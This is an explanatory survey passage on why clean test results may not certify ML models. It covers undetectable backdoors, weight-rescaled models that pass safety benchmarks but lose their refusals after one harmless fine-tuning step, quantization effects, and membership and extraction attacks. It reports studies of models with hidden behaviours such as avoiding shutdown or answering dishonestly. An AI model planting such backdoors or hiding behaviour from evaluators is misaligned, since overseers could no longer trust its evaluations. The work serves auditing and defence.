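The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could solve one problem could use the solution to solve another that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Suppose an efficient tester had an advantage of 0.1:

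1. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature.
2. If none of the tester's queries contains one, the answers are the same for both models and the tester can only guess. The advantage is therefore at most half the probability that some query contains a valid signature, so this probability must be at least 20%.
3. A forger who knows only the public key could run the tester on a simulated backdoored model, check every query with the public key and keep any valid signature.
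4. The forger would then succeed in at least 20% of attempts, which contradicts the assumption that forgery is infeasible.

The same reasoning works for any advantage that isn't negligible. The bound has the same form as the one for randomly drawn rare prompts. Here, though, a tester can choose the queries freely, but finding a suitable one would take too much computation. If the best attack on a signature scheme takes 2^128 steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 10^22 years to carry it out.

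Without the key, a tester cannot feasibly find a single input on which the two models disagree, even with access to the original model. A tester with unlimited time could find one by trying every possible input, so the models are only computationally indistinguishable. The difference between them is still large, because anyone with the key can change a small part of almost any input and choose the model's answer.

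The theorem covers classifiers and models that predict a number, not chatbots. Srivastava states a similar result for black-box safety evaluation. In that result, someone with a secret can make a deployed model behave unsafely on every input, while an efficient evaluator without the secret has only a negligible advantage.

### When the tester can read the weights

The black-box theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who inspects the model itself. An expert might recognise the mechanism, but even then could not find an input that activates it.

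Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove two results for white-box testers, who can see all the weights and the training data. In both, the company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient tester can detect the backdoor if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and computer scientists believe.

These results apply only to networks with one hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, so they cover far fewer models than the black-box theorem. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that large pre-trained models do not meet this condition, because training has changed their weights in ways that no simple formula describes.

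Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also object, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, that the 2022 paper does not examine whether someone without the key could manipulate the model just as well by ordinary means. They say that in one of the two white-box cases, an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the person who planted the backdoor.

Their own result extends to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. The networks must take whole numbers as inputs and begin with a fixed random layer that compresses them. The later layers must neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. Someone who knows the secret can change any input substantially while leaving the network's output almost unchanged. If the first layer compresses n inputs to m values, the total variation distance between backdoored and honest networks is at most about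 √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. When n is 10,000 times m, this bound is roughly 0.01, which would limit every tester's advantage to about 0.005.

| Result | What the tester sees | Models covered | Testers that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, black-box | Answers to chosen inputs | Classifiers from any training procedure | All efficient ones |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, white-box | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | All efficient ones |
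| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | All, apart from a small advantage |

One of these networks can have a backdoor even if an unlimited tester can hardly tell it apart from an honest one. Honest networks of this kind also have pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer builds the first layer around a known pair. The real difference is that the trainer knows such a pair, and no test that compares models can detect this, however powerful it is. If the trainer reveals the pair, anyone can confirm with two queries that the outputs are almost the same. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use such a pair to prove who made a model.

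White-box results are harder to obtain for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe earlier work that obtains them for some language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method for making programs unreadable. The method is far from practical, and in that work even the honest models have to contain obfuscated programs.

### What follows for an ordinary test

These theorems prove that someone who controls a model's training could plant a backdoor in it. They don't prove that anyone has done so or that ordinary training creates backdoors by accident, so they aren't evidence that any model in use has one. Similarly, the GAN theorem proves that generators with little variety can satisfy a discriminator, but the evidence that some real generators did so came from the birthday test.

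The theorems limit what a clean test result can show. Suppose an auditor thinks one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. If a test detects a crude type of backdoor 90% of the time, with no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of that type to about 1 in 10,000. For a backdoor covered by the black-box theorem, a clean result leaves the probability at practically 1 in 1,000, because the test almost always comes back clean whether or not the backdoor is there. The auditor would have to rely on other evidence, such as who trained the model and how.

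A few classifiers' failure to distinguish two models is much weaker evidence of similarity than a proof that no efficient tester can succeed, because the proof also covers programs that nobody has written yet. The proof assumes that signatures are hard to forge, but cryptographers have tried to break widely used signature schemes for decades, and anyone who refuted the theorem for such a scheme would also have learned to forge its signatures. A new classifier could succeed where three others failed without disproving any such assumption. The first three may have been poorly trained, as some of Hasan's RoBERTa classifiers probably were.

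A trained discriminator's failure also shows less than the GAN theorem does. Arora and colleagues prove that every setting of the discriminator's parameters fails, whereas an experiment tests only the settings that training reaches. Even a proof that all efficient testers fail doesn't show that two models are the same, since the backdoored loan model passes every feasible black-box test and still approves whatever the key holder wants.

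### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Further training may not change a network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. Users who tried to retrain such a network would notice that it wasn't changing, though.

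The user can also smooth the model by averaging its answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. This works if the backdoor needs only small changes to an input and the user knows roughly how small. A company that expects the defence can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. It can also corrupt the answers for all inputs close to a chosen one, so that the average is wrong too.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this weakness by querying the model at random points instead of near the suspicious input. Their example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, with results wrapping round at some maximum as on a clock, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The program may be wrong on x + y itself, but the user almost never submits that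 exact sum. If errors in the three steps are independent, one attempt succeeds about 61% of the time, and the majority answer from 101 attempts is right about 99% of the time.

The same approach can protect a model that predicts a number, provided the true values lie close to a linear function of the inputs:

1. The user picks two random points on a straight line with the input of interest. Each point on its own has the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so the model is probably accurate there.
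2. The user queries the model at both points, draws a straight line through its answers and reads off the value at the input of interest.
3. The user repeats this with new points and takes the median, which limits the influence of any corrupted answers.

The number of queries does not depend on the number of input variables, whereas training a new linear model takes at least as many labelled examples as there are variables, up to a constant factor. The method needs only black-box access and assumes only that the supplied model is accurate on ordinary inputs, which the user can check on a random sample. Its main drawback is that it magnifies small errors, roughly in proportion to the number of variables. A refined version magnifies them somewhat less if the noise in the true values is not malicious.

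For other kinds of data, including some that small decision trees describe well, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can produce an entire clean model. They use the supplied model to find which combinations of variables matter, then estimate the weight of each combination from fresh data. Whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor, the result has almost the same distribution as a clean model of the user's choosing, with negligible total variation distance between them. They can prove this indistinguishability because they designed the repair procedure themselves.

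All these repairs require knowing something about the correct answers, for example that they are nearly linear. Nobody has found a comparably simple rule for chatbots that connects the right answer to one prompt with the right answers to randomly chosen others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence that such repairs might one day work on real models. In related work, Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu treat the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, and find that defence is possible in some cases but not in others.

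Another approach is to prevent backdoors during training by requiring the company to prove that it followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their white-box backdoors change only those numbers. The customer could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. But customers often hire a company for its expertise as well as its computers, and if the company designs the training procedure, there is no agreed procedure to check the training against.

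## Two networks with the same outputs and different weights

A backdoored model and its honest counterpart differ on some inputs, even if nobody without the key can find one. But two networks with different weights can also agree on every input. Every tester then has an advantage of exactly zero, even with unlimited queries and computing power. The difference in weights can still matter when someone trains or compresses the networks.

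### Two numbers and one training step

The smallest example is a network with two weights. It multiplies its input x by w1 and the result by w2:

y = w2 · w1 · x.

With weights (1, 1) or (2, 0.5), the network returns its input unchanged, so no query can tell the two versions apart.

Now a developer trains both versions on the same data point, an input of 1 with a correct output of 2. The loss is ½(y − 2)², where y is the network's output. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to its gradient. For an input of 1, each weight's gradient is the error, y − 2, times the other weight. Both versions output 1, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, each weight grows by 0.1 times the other weight.

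| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | (2.05, 0.7) | 1.435 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | (10.01, 1.1) | 11.011 |

The last row shows a more extreme version, which overshoots the target of 2 after the same step.

A tester who can only send inputs cannot distinguish the two networks better than by guessing. If the tester can also request a training step, as some providers' fine-tuning services allow, one step and one query are enough to tell them apart every time.

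Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, described this effect in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. They showed that two networks related in this way can compute very different functions after a single update by plain gradient descent. They also designed a training rule that removes the difference. In the example above, this rule divides each gradient by the square of the other weight. The weights (1, 1) then become (1.1, 1.1), and (2, 0.5) become (2.2, 0.55), so both versions output 1.21. The effect of an update therefore depends on the training method as well as on the weights.

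### A theorem about further training

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, apply the same idea to whole layers. In a network with two successive linear layers, the weights form matrices W1 and W2, and the output is W2W1x. Take any invertible matrix M, meaning one whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo. Then

W2W1 = (W2M)(M⁻¹W1).

A network with layers M⁻¹W1 and W2M gives exactly the same outputs as the original, but its gradients are different.

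They call a model aligned if it gives none of the answers on a list of forbidden prompt-answer pairs. It is robustly aligned with respect to a set of training data if this remains true after one gradient step on those data, whatever the step size. Their theorem covers any non-empty list of forbidden pairs and any non-empty set of training data, under mild conditions:

Alignment does not imply robust alignment, and no black-box evaluation can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries.

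The proof builds a model that passes every test and fails after the update:

1. Start with a model that stays aligned after the update, and write its last layer as a product W2W1.
2. Insert M and M⁻¹. Every output stays the same.
3. Take one gradient step of size η. Write S for M times its transpose, and x̄ for the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. The new output for an input x0 is

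   old output − η(x̄·x0)·W2SW2ᵀ − η(W1x̄)·S⁻¹(W1x0) + a term that does not depend on M.

4. Choose M so that this new output equals a forbidden answer.

In the two-number example, both terms containing S change the output in the same direction, so rescaling the weights can't produce every result. With at least two hidden units (the values passed between the two layers), the term with S⁻¹ can have either sign and any size, so a suitable M can produce any new output for x0. The conditions exclude, for example, a model that already fits the training data perfectly, because its gradients would be zero and the step would change nothing.

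A larger network can have more hidden failures. Under similar conditions, a layer with h hidden units has enough freedom to set the new outputs for h − 2 different inputs at once.

In the theorem, M depends on the training data and the step size. The theorem therefore shows that for each update there is a model that fails after it, but not that one model fails after every update. This makes a developer who chooses the training data after receiving the model harder to target. The detailed proof is also for a network that outputs a number and an update that changes only its last two layers.

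### One harmless update to a language model

Bakman and colleagues also tested specially prepared versions of two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The update was a single gradient step on harmless data, in most cases ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the share of answers that an automated judge rated safe on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of general instructions, and GSM8K is a set of maths problems.

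| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| Llama, prepared | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.223 | 0.923 |
| Mistral, ordinary | 0.852 | 0.809 | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| Mistral, prepared | 0.948 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.853 |

Before the Alpaca update, a tester who saw only the judge's verdict on one answer would have had an advantage of about 0.01 in telling the two Llama models apart, and after it, 0.44. The prepared Mistral model scored as safer than the ordinary one before the update, so an evaluator choosing by that score would have picked the wrong model.

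The failures extended beyond harmful requests to honesty and privacy. A prepared Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.549 to 0.062 after the Alpaca update, because it had begun to answer dishonestly. In a privacy test, a prepared model before the update revealed none of the information it was supposed to have forgotten, but afterwards it revealed all of it.

The maths data had much less effect, which fits the proof, where the result depends on the choice of training data. Step size also mattered. With a step one tenth as large, Bakman and colleagues did not obtain a model that looked safe before an update and failed after it. The Llama model they prepared for that step size scored only 0.54 on AdvBench before any update.

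Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that their prepared models, unlike those in the theorem, did not produce exactly the same outputs as ordinary ones. The published scores suggest a difference. On HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions, the ordinary Llama model scored 0.966 and the prepared one 0.947 before the update. If the scores cover all the questions, this gap is nearly three standard errors. A thorough tester might therefore have noticed that the models differed, but would not have learned from this what an update would do. Bakman and colleagues reply that someone could prepare a model to pass any fixed benchmark.

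It is also unknown whether such extreme fragility ever arises in ordinary training. The paper doesn't claim that it does, though it suggests that milder forms may occur, such as failures after many harmless updates. The ordinary Llama model in the paper's experiment hardly changed.

### Exact copies of real models

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that real Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can have different weights but exactly the same outputs. A Transformer contains many attention heads, which determine how much each word influences the processing of the others. Part of each head's calculation depends only on the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying one matrix by a nonzero number and dividing the other by the same number doesn't change the outputs. Kim rescaled several trained models in this way and confirmed that their predictions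 stayed the same.

The copies could still perform differently after Kim pruned them. Developers sometimes prune a model by removing the attention heads with the smallest gradients, on the assumption that these matter least. Kim applied the same pruning rule to two copies of ELECTRA, a language model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. The rule removed 22 heads from each copy, but four of the 22 differed between the copies. One pruned copy labelled 94.84% of reviews correctly and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing.

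This was the largest effect in 14 such comparisons, and Kim had rescaled the copies deliberately. Ordinary training seems to produce much milder imbalances, since balancing the paired matrices in eight public models took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. An evaluator needs the weights to balance the matrices, but doing so before measuring the gradients led to the same pruning decisions for both copies in every test.

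Access to the weights also lets an evaluator train a model and test it again. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes experiments on five models with a known hidden behaviour, such as laziness or avoiding shutdown. Training adjusted 5% of each model's weights on examples of that behaviour. All five then showed it more strongly than control models given the same training. The method requires a control model and a guess about which behaviour to look for.

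### What exact equality guarantees

If the advantage is exactly zero for every tester, any conclusion about one frozen model's behaviour on the tested interface also holds for the other. For example, a prompt that gets past one model's safety training works equally often on the other. Kim points out that small changes to the input also affect both models in the same way, because the effect depends only on the function each model computes.

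The guarantee covers only what the testers could do. If they saw only text, it doesn't cover an interface that also reveals the probability of each word. It also no longer holds once someone changes the weights, which a provider may do without further training.

### After quantization

Quantization, which some API providers use, rounds the weights. In the two-number example, rounding to whole numbers leaves the weights (1, 1) unchanged, so the network still outputs 1 for an input of 1. The weights (2, 0.5) become (2, 0) or (2, 1), depending on how the program rounds 0.5, so the output becomes 0 or 2.

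In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in LLaMA-2 7B. They made 100 versions of the model, each with a random rotation applied to its internal values and reversed elsewhere in the network, so all the versions had the same outputs at full precision. When they quantized the weights and internal values to 4 bits, the best version's average accuracy on reasoning tasks was 13 percentage points higher than the worst version's. A few unusually large values widen the range the rounding grid must cover, which leaves fewer steps for the other values, and some rotations spread the large values out better than others.

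Quantization can also change what a model refuses. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) sent Llama-3.2-3B 400 prompts designed to get past safety training. The original complied with 45.0% of them and a 4-bit version with 34.8%. An 8-bit version showed no significant change. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not simply become safer.

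The direction of the change depended on the specific rounding errors. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, while reversing the sign of the real errors appeared to reverse the effect. Another 4-bit format caused no significant change. Kaya tested only three small models and used a language-model judge for these figures. These findings and the SpinQuant result suggest that two models with identical outputs could refuse different requests after quantization, though neither experiment tested this directly.

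Rounding can also erase a difference that developers introduced on purpose. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove particular information from a model. According to *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), unlearning often changes the weights so little that the old and new values round to the same number. For example, 0.52 and 0.49 both become 0.5 on a grid with steps of 0.1. The quantized model then recovers much of the information, so a test of the full-precision model can't show that the information is gone.

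### Internal reasoning and origin

Identical outputs do not show how a model reaches its answers. One program might add two numbers, while another looks up the sum in a table. If the table covers every permitted input, no query can tell them apart.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how much a network's internal activity can vary while its outputs on a task stay the same. In networks with two linear layers, they found that it can vary almost freely. For example, they could arrange the internal values for a set of items in the shape of an elephant. Requiring the network to tolerate random errors in its weights removed much of this freedom. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to nonlinear networks.

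Networks with different internal arrangements can have the same reasoning. The networks with M and M⁻¹ inserted arguably perform the same calculation in different coordinates. But a change of coordinates still matters to an evaluator who reads internal activity. A direction that distinguishes tests from real use in one model, like those Heidari and colleagues looked for, may mean something else in a copy with the same outputs.

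Outputs also provide limited evidence about a model's origin. Two large models that agree exactly on every input almost certainly have a common source, since separate training runs practically never produce the same function. But agreement does not show which model came first or who altered it to make the second. Someone who copies a model can change its weights by inserting a matrix M and its inverse M⁻¹, so a simple comparison of the files would not reveal the copying.

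A model's internal activity may preserve some of its history. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared small networks with different training histories after 50,000 further updates on the same data. Their average accuracies were 98.48% and 98.32%, but their internal activity still differed. They also disagreed on 2.93% of predictions, so a tester could have told them apart by their outputs.

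## Membership tests and the extraction of training data

A model's outputs can reveal which texts it was trained on. In a membership test, also called a membership inference attack, a tester uses these outputs to guess whether a given text was in the training data. An author might want to know this about a novel, or an evaluator about benchmark questions. A low advantage doesn't establish that the training data are safe, though developers who test their own models often take it as a sign that they are. The attack may have been too weak, or a few exposed records may barely change the average. A low advantage also doesn't show whether the model will recite a text word for word.

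### The membership game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the test as a game:

1. The challenger trains a model on a random set of records.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin in secret, then picks either a record from the training set or a new one from the same source.
3. The tester receives the record and access to the model, and guesses whether the record was in the training set.

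The advantage is again how far the tester's accuracy is from one half. The coin flip now determines the record instead of the system, but the tester still has to distinguish a model that trained on the record from one that did not.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the text, which is the average of −log(probability) over the text's tokens. Training lowers the loss on training texts, so the tester guesses "member" when the loss is below some cut-off. But the loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so a nursery rhyme has a low loss in almost any model and a list of serial numbers has a high one. A reference attack corrects for this by subtracting the loss of another model, ideally one that wasn't trained on the text. Both attacks need the probabilities of individual tokens, which many APIs don't return.

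### Weak attacks and strong ones

Early results on language models looked reassuring. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. On the Pile as a whole, the best attack on the largest model had an AUC of 0.558, which is an advantage of about 0.04 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

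Duan and colleagues suggest that a text leaves little trace when a model sees it about once among billions of others. Texts outside the training set also overlap with those in it. In the average non-member Wikipedia article, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences occurred somewhere in the training data. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks may also have been too weak.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated this possibility with LiRA, an attack that Carlini and colleagues had designed. It works in three steps:

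1. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection, so that every text is in the training data of about half of them.
2. For the text in question, the attacker fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that did not.
3. The attacker checks which curve makes the target model's loss more likely.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models per attack to give each text its own cut-off. After one pass through an amount of text suited to each model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, or an advantage of roughly 0.03 to 0.14. The AUC did not rise or fall steadily with size. It was highest for a model with 85 million parameters, and the billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.553.

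Training on texts more than once made them much easier to identify. For a model with 44 million parameters, the membership test had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through the data, but 0.744 when the model went through half the data twice. Fine-tuning usually means several passes through a small data set, and *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuned models as far more vulnerable than pre-trained ones. A near-chance result on a pre-trained model is therefore no reason to expect a similar result after a company has fine-tuned it on customer emails.

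Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks can achieve. That is a reasonable working assumption, but nobody has proved that LiRA is the best possible attack.

### Texts that differ in date or topic

A badly designed test can also make the advantage look too high. Researchers often don't know exactly what a model trained on, so some took texts from before its training cut-off as members and later ones as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the flaw in one such benchmark, WikiMIA, whose members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and whose non-members are articles from after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained a simple word-counting classifier on these texts, with no access to the language model. The classifier recognised 94.7% of the members and wrongly flagged 5% of the non-members, an advantage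 of about 0.45.

Duan and colleagues showed how strongly the dates of the texts affect an attack's measured success. Their reference attack on the largest Pythia model had an AUC of 0.579 when members and non-members were Wikipedia articles from the same period. With the same model and attack, the AUC rose to 0.796 when they replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 or later. Removing non-members that overlap with the training data can create a similar difference between members and non-members, because the remaining texts are unusual. A classifier that sees only the texts can reveal such differences, like Hasan's check with the prompts alone.

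Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using a model saved partway through training. They count the texts it has already processed as members and those later in the shuffled training order as non-members. Classifiers without access to the model did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Six published attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters also performed near chance, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. They lacked the resources to run an attack like LiRA, so their result covers only attacks that need little compute.

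Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, combined a clean comparison with a much better reference. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. They then repeated the last pre-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the chosen documents inserted. The reference was the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions. Their main results concern 4,832 pairs that the model had not seen before, with one document from each pair inserted once.

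| Experiment | Attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, Pythia up to 12B | Five attacks without new training | below 0.6, except on code |
| Wang and colleagues, Pythia up to 2.8B | Six attacks without new training | 0.487–0.513 |
| Hayes and colleagues, GPT-2 type up to 1B | LiRA with 128 reference models | 0.547–0.699 |
| Banaei and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B | No reference model | within 0.07 of 0.5 |
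| Banaei and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B | Reference with a different data order | about 0.75 |
| Banaei and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B | Reference identical except for the insertions | 0.767 |

The three results for OLMo are for the same model and the same documents, so the differences between them come from the attack. A developer who had tried only attacks without a reference model would have concluded that training on a document once leaves almost no trace. No outsider has the identical reference model, but anyone with the published recipe and enough computing power could train the one with a different data order.

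Even with the best reference, a paper's topic can mislead a tester. Training on the arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted also made arXiv papers they had not inserted more likely. The log-probability of the papers they had not inserted rose by 0.042 per token on average, and that of the inserted papers rose by only about 0.023 more. A tester who compared the two models without a matched control could easily mistake an unseen paper for a member.

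### One exposed record in a hundred

Suppose a strong tester always knows whether a record was in the training data for 1% of records and can only guess for the other 99%. The tester's accuracy is

0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0.5 = 0.505,

so the advantage is 0.005. If a hospital trained the model on 10,000 patients' records, about 100 patients would be completely exposed. Another tester might be right 50.5% of the time on every record. The advantage is the same, but no patient has much to fear from this tester.

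The two testers differ in their true-positive rate (the share of members correctly flagged) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged). The first tester can flag only the certain cases and so finds 1% of the members without any false positives. The second has no certain cases, so bringing the false-positive rate down to 0.1% means withdrawing nearly all flags at random, which leaves only about 0.1% of the members correctly flagged.

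Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate at false-positive rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They argue that an attack that reliably exposes a few people has succeeded, whatever its average accuracy. False positives also matter more when members are rare. If one candidate in 100 is a member, an attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members will flag 66 non-members for every member.

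An experiment with an image classifier shows how misleading accuracy can be. The loss attack was right 60% of the time, an advantage of 0.10. But it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, which it classed as non-members, but recognising non-members is of little use to someone trying to expose training data. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

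The recommended figure, the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, takes more data to estimate. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means a single false positive. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) adds that training a new model for each round, as the game literally requires, is often impractical because it would take too many models. The true-positive rate is also still an average over members, so it can be near zero even when one patient is exposed.

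A test can also do fairly well on average and still identify very few members reliably. Using the same reference and one cut-off for all documents, Banaei and colleagues found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, despite the AUC of 0.767. A refined score raised this to 8.8%, and separate cut-offs for each source raised it further to 31.4%, so the low first figure was largely due to the method.

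Weak evidence about single documents adds up across a collection, as it does across many answers from one model. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership tests work on language models only when the tester has many documents. In the OLMo experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for 80% power at the 5% significance level. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, the test needed 87. A publisher with a few dozen articles might therefore be able to show that a developer used the collection, even if no single article proves it. The publisher would also need comparable articles that the developer certainly did not use.

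### Knowing that a text was there and getting it out

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that a model that resists membership tests does not necessarily resist stronger attacks, such as extraction, in which the attacker gets the model to output a training text. Such a model should resist them if membership inference is "the most general form of data leakage", as *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes it.

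A model outputs a certain passage with probability p1 if it was trained on that passage and p0 if it was not. A membership test checks for a difference between p1 and p0, but the chance of extracting the passage from the trained model depends only on p1.

Suppose a model would recite a famous speech 90% of the time whether or not one particular copy was in its training data. Reciting the speech then doesn't show whether that copy was used, but anyone can still extract the speech. Now suppose that training on a random account number raises the probability that a model outputs it from one in a trillion to one in 100 million. A tester with good reference models might easily notice this 10,000-fold increase, but an attacker would need about 100 million attempts on average to extract the number.

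Hayes and colleagues found that the membership test LiRA can identify training texts that are hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

A low advantage does limit extraction in one respect. If no tester has an advantage above α on the passage, the two probabilities differ by at most 2α, like the rates of a behaviour in testing and in use, so

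p1 ≤ p0 + 2α.

The limit applies to the increase caused by training on the passage, and p0 can have any value. It also requires that every tester's advantage be limited for that particular passage.

Whether a high p0 matters depends on the harm. If the model would have output a sentence even without a particular person's data, the output is weak evidence of whether those data were in the training set. But a publisher whose book the model recites has no reason to care which copy the model learned it from.

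### Counting the attempts

Liu and colleagues propose measuring extraction directly. An API is (l, b)-inextractable for a set of protected texts if an attacker needs at least 2^b attempts, on average, to elicit any sequence of at least l tokens from that set. If the most extractable sequence appears with probability p in the best single attempt, then

b = −log₂ p.

With b = 0, the first attempt always succeeds. With b = 10, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts, and with b = 32, about 4.3 billion.

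To estimate b, they give the model the original text and record the model's rank for each correct next token. If the correct token has rank r, r − 1 other tokens rank above it, so an attacker can't raise its probability above 1/r, even by restricting the model to its r most likely tokens and increasing the temperature until all of them are about equally likely. Multiplying these limits gives a limit for the whole sequence. For five tokens with ranks 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4, the limit is 1/8, so b = 3.

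This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because a real attacker doesn't know the ranks. It may be too optimistic in another respect, because the definition covers every possible prompt while the estimate assumes that the original preceding text is the best one. In the paper's experiments, optimised prompts hardly did better than 50 tokens of the original text, which supports the assumption without proving it. If an API reveals only a few token probabilities, the estimate also uses the model's ordinary probabilities for lower-ranked tokens.

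Sampling settings can hide extractable text no matter how many attempts the tester makes. Liu and colleagues examined about 900,000 sequences of 50 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B. Under an earlier method that always samples from the 40 most likely tokens, at most about 1.5% of the sequences counted as extractable, even with 100,000 attempts. A sequence that contains a less likely token can't appear under this setting, but it can under another.

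They also tested defences on passages from books. In the original Llama model, 20% of the sequences were extractable at b = 32. Training the model to follow instructions, and then to avoid reciting its training data, lowered this to 0.4%. Adding API restrictions lowered it further, to 0.03%.

### When the two risks go together

How well membership scores predict extraction depends on how the tester calculates them. Liu and colleagues compared four scores on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on Enron emails. Raw loss and a similar score based on the least likely tokens were fairly closely related to how hard a text was to extract. The two scores that correct for how predictable a text is in general were less closely related to it. One of these, the reference attack, was the best of the four at identifying members but the least informative about extraction.

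Raw loss measures the probability the model assigns to a text, which is close to p1. Subtracting a reference model's loss leaves mainly the increase over p0. So a better membership attack can be worse at predicting extraction. For example, form emails were among the texts most at risk of extraction because they are repetitive, but their repetitiveness did not make them especially easy to identify as members.

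The relation was also stronger for longer sequences. Short sequences often occur in both members and non-members. If a text is so unusual that p0 is practically zero, a model that reproduces it was almost certainly trained on it, so if the text is easy to extract, it is also easy to identify as a member.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Developers can also limit every tester's advantage by proof, using differential privacy. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of possible models,

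Pr(D produces a model in the set) ≤ e^ε · Pr(D′ produces a model in the set) + δ.

The usual method limits how much each record can influence a training step and then adds random noise.

The limit on the advantage follows directly. Write a for the probability that a tester says "member" when the record was in the data, and b for the probability when it was not. With δ = 0, a is at most e^ε · b, and 1 − b is at most e^ε · (1 − a). The largest difference a − b that satisfies both conditions is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The advantage is half of that, and with δ included the limit becomes

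advantage ≤ ½ · (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Liu and colleagues give the bound without the factor ½ because they use the other convention.

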